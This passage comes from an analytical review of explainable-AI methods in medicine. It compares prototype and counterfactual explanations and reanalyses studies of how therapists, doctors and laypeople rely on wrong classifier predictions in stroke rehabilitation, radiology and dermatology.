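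Even if the real prototypes did help, generated ones might not. If the classifier matches a patient's EEG to a recording that most raters called a seizure, the doctor can compare the two and use the raters' judgement. The doctor can make the same comparison with an ABELE exemplar, but its label comes only from the classifier. A fair test would show one group of doctors real lesions with confirmed diagnoses and another group generated lesions, with the same predictions for both.

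### Similar to the model, unrelated to the doctor

All three methods rely on a measure of similarity that may not match a clinician's.

| Method | What the doctor sees | What counts as similar | Source of the example's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABELE | Generated lesions | Closeness in the autoencoder's latent space | The classifier |
| ECG method | The patient's ECG with parts of a real prototype | Shape of the waveform, allowing for stretching | The classifier, once the ECGs are combined |
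| EEG classifier | A real recording | Angle in the classifier's own latent space | Human raters |

Only the EEG classifier's measure directly reflects how it compares patients. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to infer how much features such as wave height and the distance between peaks contribute to the measure.

Suppose such a classifier used only two latent numbers, one for how regularly a pattern repeats and one for electrical interference. A patient's EEG has the values 1 and 3. One prototype, a seizure, has the values 1 and 0, and another, labelled "other", has 0 and 1. The patient's EEG is at an angle of 72° to the seizure and 18° to the other prototype, so the classifier rates the second as much more similar, although a neurologist would see nothing in common between those two EEGs except interference.

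As with the eye make-up, the neurologist might dismiss this as a bad explanation, although it accurately reveals a bad classifier.

Barnett and colleagues checked the latent space by finding each EEG's ten nearest neighbours and counting how many shared its label. Their classifier did better than an earlier black-box network for every class. This is reassuring, but two EEGs with the same label can still look quite different to a neurologist.

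Another problem with ABELE is that its autoencoder learned to rebuild photographs, not to explain the classifier. Two lesions can be close in its latent space because they have similar colours, even if the classifier ignores colour. The space still captures some medical information. After reducing it to two dimensions, Metta and colleagues trained a simple model that distinguished melanomas from benign keratosis with 86% accuracy and from moles with 79%.

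Two images can also look alike to a doctor but receive different diagnoses from the classifier. In one of ABELE's examples, the patient's lesion was a melanoma, but the classifier labelled a very similar generated image as a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. The classifier might have detected a subtle difference, or its prediction might be unstable. The autoencoder could also have caused the change, since it produced the second image but the first was a real photograph. Reconstructing the melanoma photograph with the autoencoder, without any intended change, and classifying the copy would help to distinguish these explanations. If the copy were also classified as a dermatofibroma, the reconstruction would be the cause, and the doctor could learn nothing about melanoma from comparing the two images.

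## Therapists' reliance on wrong predictions in stroke rehabilitation

ABELE's exemplars raised people's confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and radiologists were about as confident in false positives when they saw Latent Shift's videos as when they saw attributions. Neither experiment recorded whether people changed their decisions. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to judge how well stroke survivors moved. The participants then saw a classifier's predictions, many of them wrong, and could change their answers.

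### Raising a cup to the mouth

The videos show 15 stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. Each did this ten times with the arm affected by the stroke and ten times with the other arm, which gives 300 videos. A motion-sensing camera recorded the positions of their joints.

Therapists give the exercise one score from 0 to 2 for range of motion, which is how close the hand gets to the mouth, and another for compensation, which is whether the patient makes up for a weak arm with other movements, such as leaning to one side. One expert therapist, who had also examined the patients with a standard clinical test, supplied the correct answers.

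The classifier is a small neural network that uses measurements such as joint angles. Its F1 score on patients outside its training data was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Participants used two versions of the software. Both showed the prediction and an attribution, in which a chart compared the patient's two arms on the three most influential measurements according to SHAP. The second version added written counterfactuals. In one example, the classifier had given a patient the full score of 2 for range of motion. According to the text, the score would drop to 0 if the value for lifting the arm sideways fell to 0.65 and the value for bending the elbow to 0.19.

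The counterfactuals came from DiCE, which had produced impossible vital signs in the intensive-care study. To prevent this, Lee and Chew let it change only the measurements they had selected with SHAP, and only within a range taken from the patients' normal movements. They did not use a generator or show the altered movement, so participants had to imagine what an elbow value of 0.19 would look like.

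### Own judgement first, then the prediction

Each participant assessed eight exercises with each version, starting with a randomly chosen one:

1. Watch the video and give a score without help.
2. Look at the classifier's prediction and the explanation.
3. Keep the score or change it.

Lee and Chew chose the exercises so that the classifier was right about three of the eight and wrong about five. This gave them plenty of wrong predictions to study, but the classifier was far less accurate on these exercises than it usually is. The therapists averaged almost 13 years of experience, and the laypeople were students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation.

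Both versions showed an explanation with the prediction, so the experiment compares them only with each other, not with the prediction alone.

### When the prediction was right and when it was wrong

Participants generally scored the exercises more accurately after seeing a correct prediction, with either version. Wrong predictions made them less accurate. The table shows how their F1 scores (0 to 100) and their agreement with each other changed after a wrong prediction.

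| Group and version | Change in performance | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists, attribution only | −8.6 | +1.4 |
| Therapists, with counterfactuals | −2.8 | −7.9 |
| Laypeople, attribution only | −18.0 | +8.0 |
| Laypeople, with counterfactuals | −14.0 | −15.3 |

With the attribution alone, wrong predictions seem to have drawn participants towards the same wrong answers, but participants' answers became less alike when counterfactuals were shown. Right predictions increased agreement among participants with both versions, but the increase was statistically significant only with the attribution alone.

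When a prediction was wrong, adding counterfactuals reduced therapists' loss on the performance measure by about two-thirds, but laypeople's by only about a fifth. Both groups still did worse than they had unaided.

### Where the 21% comes from

Lee and Chew's abstract says that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong predictions by 21%, and Lee's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute repeats the figure. But the 21% (29 out of 136) is the net increase in right decisions across all the exercises, including those where the classifier was right.

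The paper's other counts make it possible to separate the two. With each version, the seven therapists saw a total of 35 wrong predictions and 21 right ones, and the ten laypeople saw 50 wrong and 30 right. The table compares the counterfactual version with the attribution-only version.

| Difference with counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong predictions accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 39 of 85 (46%) |
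| Fewer right predictions accepted | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 29 of 136 (21%) |

Overreliance therefore fell by 46 percentage points on this measure, more than the abstract claims. With counterfactuals, participants accepted at most 46 of the 85 wrong predictions (54%), and they accepted that many only if they had accepted all 85 with the attribution alone. The maximum is 24 of 35 for therapists and 22 of 50 for laypeople.

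The second row is less encouraging because therapists' acceptance of right predictions fell almost as much as their acceptance of wrong ones. The counterfactuals may therefore have made them follow the classifier less in general, without helping them tell when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because most of the predictions were wrong. If the same rates applied to a classifier that is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, therapists would accept about 6 fewer wrong predictions but also about 23 fewer right ones. Laypeople would accept about 11 fewer of each. This is a rough illustration, since people would probably trust a more accurate classifier more.

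The counts are also hard to reconcile with the F1 scores, because laypeople benefited more than therapists by the counts but less by the F1 scores. One possible reason is that the counts compare final answers between the two versions. If participants happened to judge the exercises better from the start in the counterfactual version, the counts would include that difference in the counterfactuals' apparent benefit. A participant could also reject a wrong score of 2 but still be wrong, by giving a 1 when the correct answer was 0. The F1 changes are probably the safer measure, because they compare participants' answers before and after they saw the prediction.

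Both measures are very uncertain because only seven therapists took part. They accepted eleven fewer wrong predictions in total, which is between one and two per therapist. A single therapist who accepted all five wrong predictions with one version and none with the other would account for almost half of that difference. The therapists' net gain of five right decisions met only a lenient threshold for significance (P < .1). Lee and Chew acknowledge the small sample and note that they tested only one clinical task.

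### Checking the evidence or just taking longer

Lee and Chew think people can accept an attribution at a glance, because it lists evidence for the prediction. Comparing a counterfactual with the patient's actual movement should make them check the evidence more carefully. The idea draws on earlier research into "cognitive forcing", designing software so that users have to think before they accept its advice.

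The experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Therapists took 70 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 49 without, and the extra time may have led them to reconsider, regardless of the text's content. Adding an equally long but uninformative text to the attribution would have tested this.

The text may also have irritated participants. They found the counterfactual version more frustrating and less useful, and their average trust in it was 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the attribution alone. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the classifier's accuracy of 37.5%. But an irritated user might give the same rating without noticing any errors, and irritation would also explain why therapists accepted fewer correct predictions.

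Alternatively, an odd counterfactual may have alerted therapists to the error. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives full marks to a patient who barely bends the elbow, and the explanation is that the score would drop if the elbow bent less. A therapist who had just watched the video would realise that something was wrong. Unlike extra time or irritation, this would mainly affect reliance on wrong predictions.

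Counterfactuals don't always make people more sceptical. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI system more when given counterfactuals with a range of values than when given no explanation, but not when key features were hidden. Counterfactuals with a single value, like DiCE's, had no significant effect on reliance.

*Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) later used the same exercise to test real examples. It introduced 16 therapists to a classifier by showing them patients with similar movements, along with how well the classifier had done on each patient and how far human raters had agreed. The therapists then made a higher share of right decisions than with attributions alone. Unlike counterfactuals, these examples give therapists direct evidence of how often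 the classifier is wrong about similar patients.

### Correct explanations for wrong advice

Two larger experiments examined how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Neither tested generated examples, so they are only indirect evidence about counterfactuals and generated prototypes.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, and 70% of its suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can describe a shadow on the lung accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis.

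Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with both kinds of explanation. On average, they still ranked the written explanation alone highest. They were most easily misled when the text supporting a wrong suggestion was largely correct, and were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.

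By contrast, explanations with many errors helped participants notice wrong suggestions, particularly when the explanations included a heatmap. This makes it more plausible that odd counterfactuals exposed the classifier's mistakes in the stroke experiment. But poor explanations also led participants to reject correct suggestions. If generated images have the same effect, a more realistic generator could make wrong predictions harder to spot by removing oddities that might make a doctor suspicious.

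The results also suggest that taking longer is not enough to catch wrong suggestions. Participants spent 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with the written explanation and 43.1 seconds with both kinds, compared with 36.0 seconds without a written explanation. Accuracy on wrong suggestions differed between the two conditions with text despite the similar times. However, counterfactuals added 21 seconds to the therapists' decisions, about three times as much as the text added to the X-ray readings, so time could still have played a part in the therapists' results.

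### Expertise and timing in dermatology

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system that classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how the system changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
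|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the system was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The similar images, which are the explanations closest to prototypes, were real photographs from a database, but like ABELE's exemplars they always matched the prediction, even when it was wrong.

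The researchers also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in each photograph. Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But without help, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen much.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. This measure also has a flaw, because it counts people who ignored the AI but didn't know the answer. Expertise plausibly still helps, and in the stroke experiment wrong predictions also harmed therapists less than laypeople.

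Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's or saw the AI's answer from the start. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of members of the public who were deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although this was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among doctors who received text from the language model, the share rose by 19 points.

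The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Lee and Chew's participants always did this, which may have helped them resist wrong predictions with either version of the software. Ward staff often see an alert before they have assessed the patient, so they might rely on it more.
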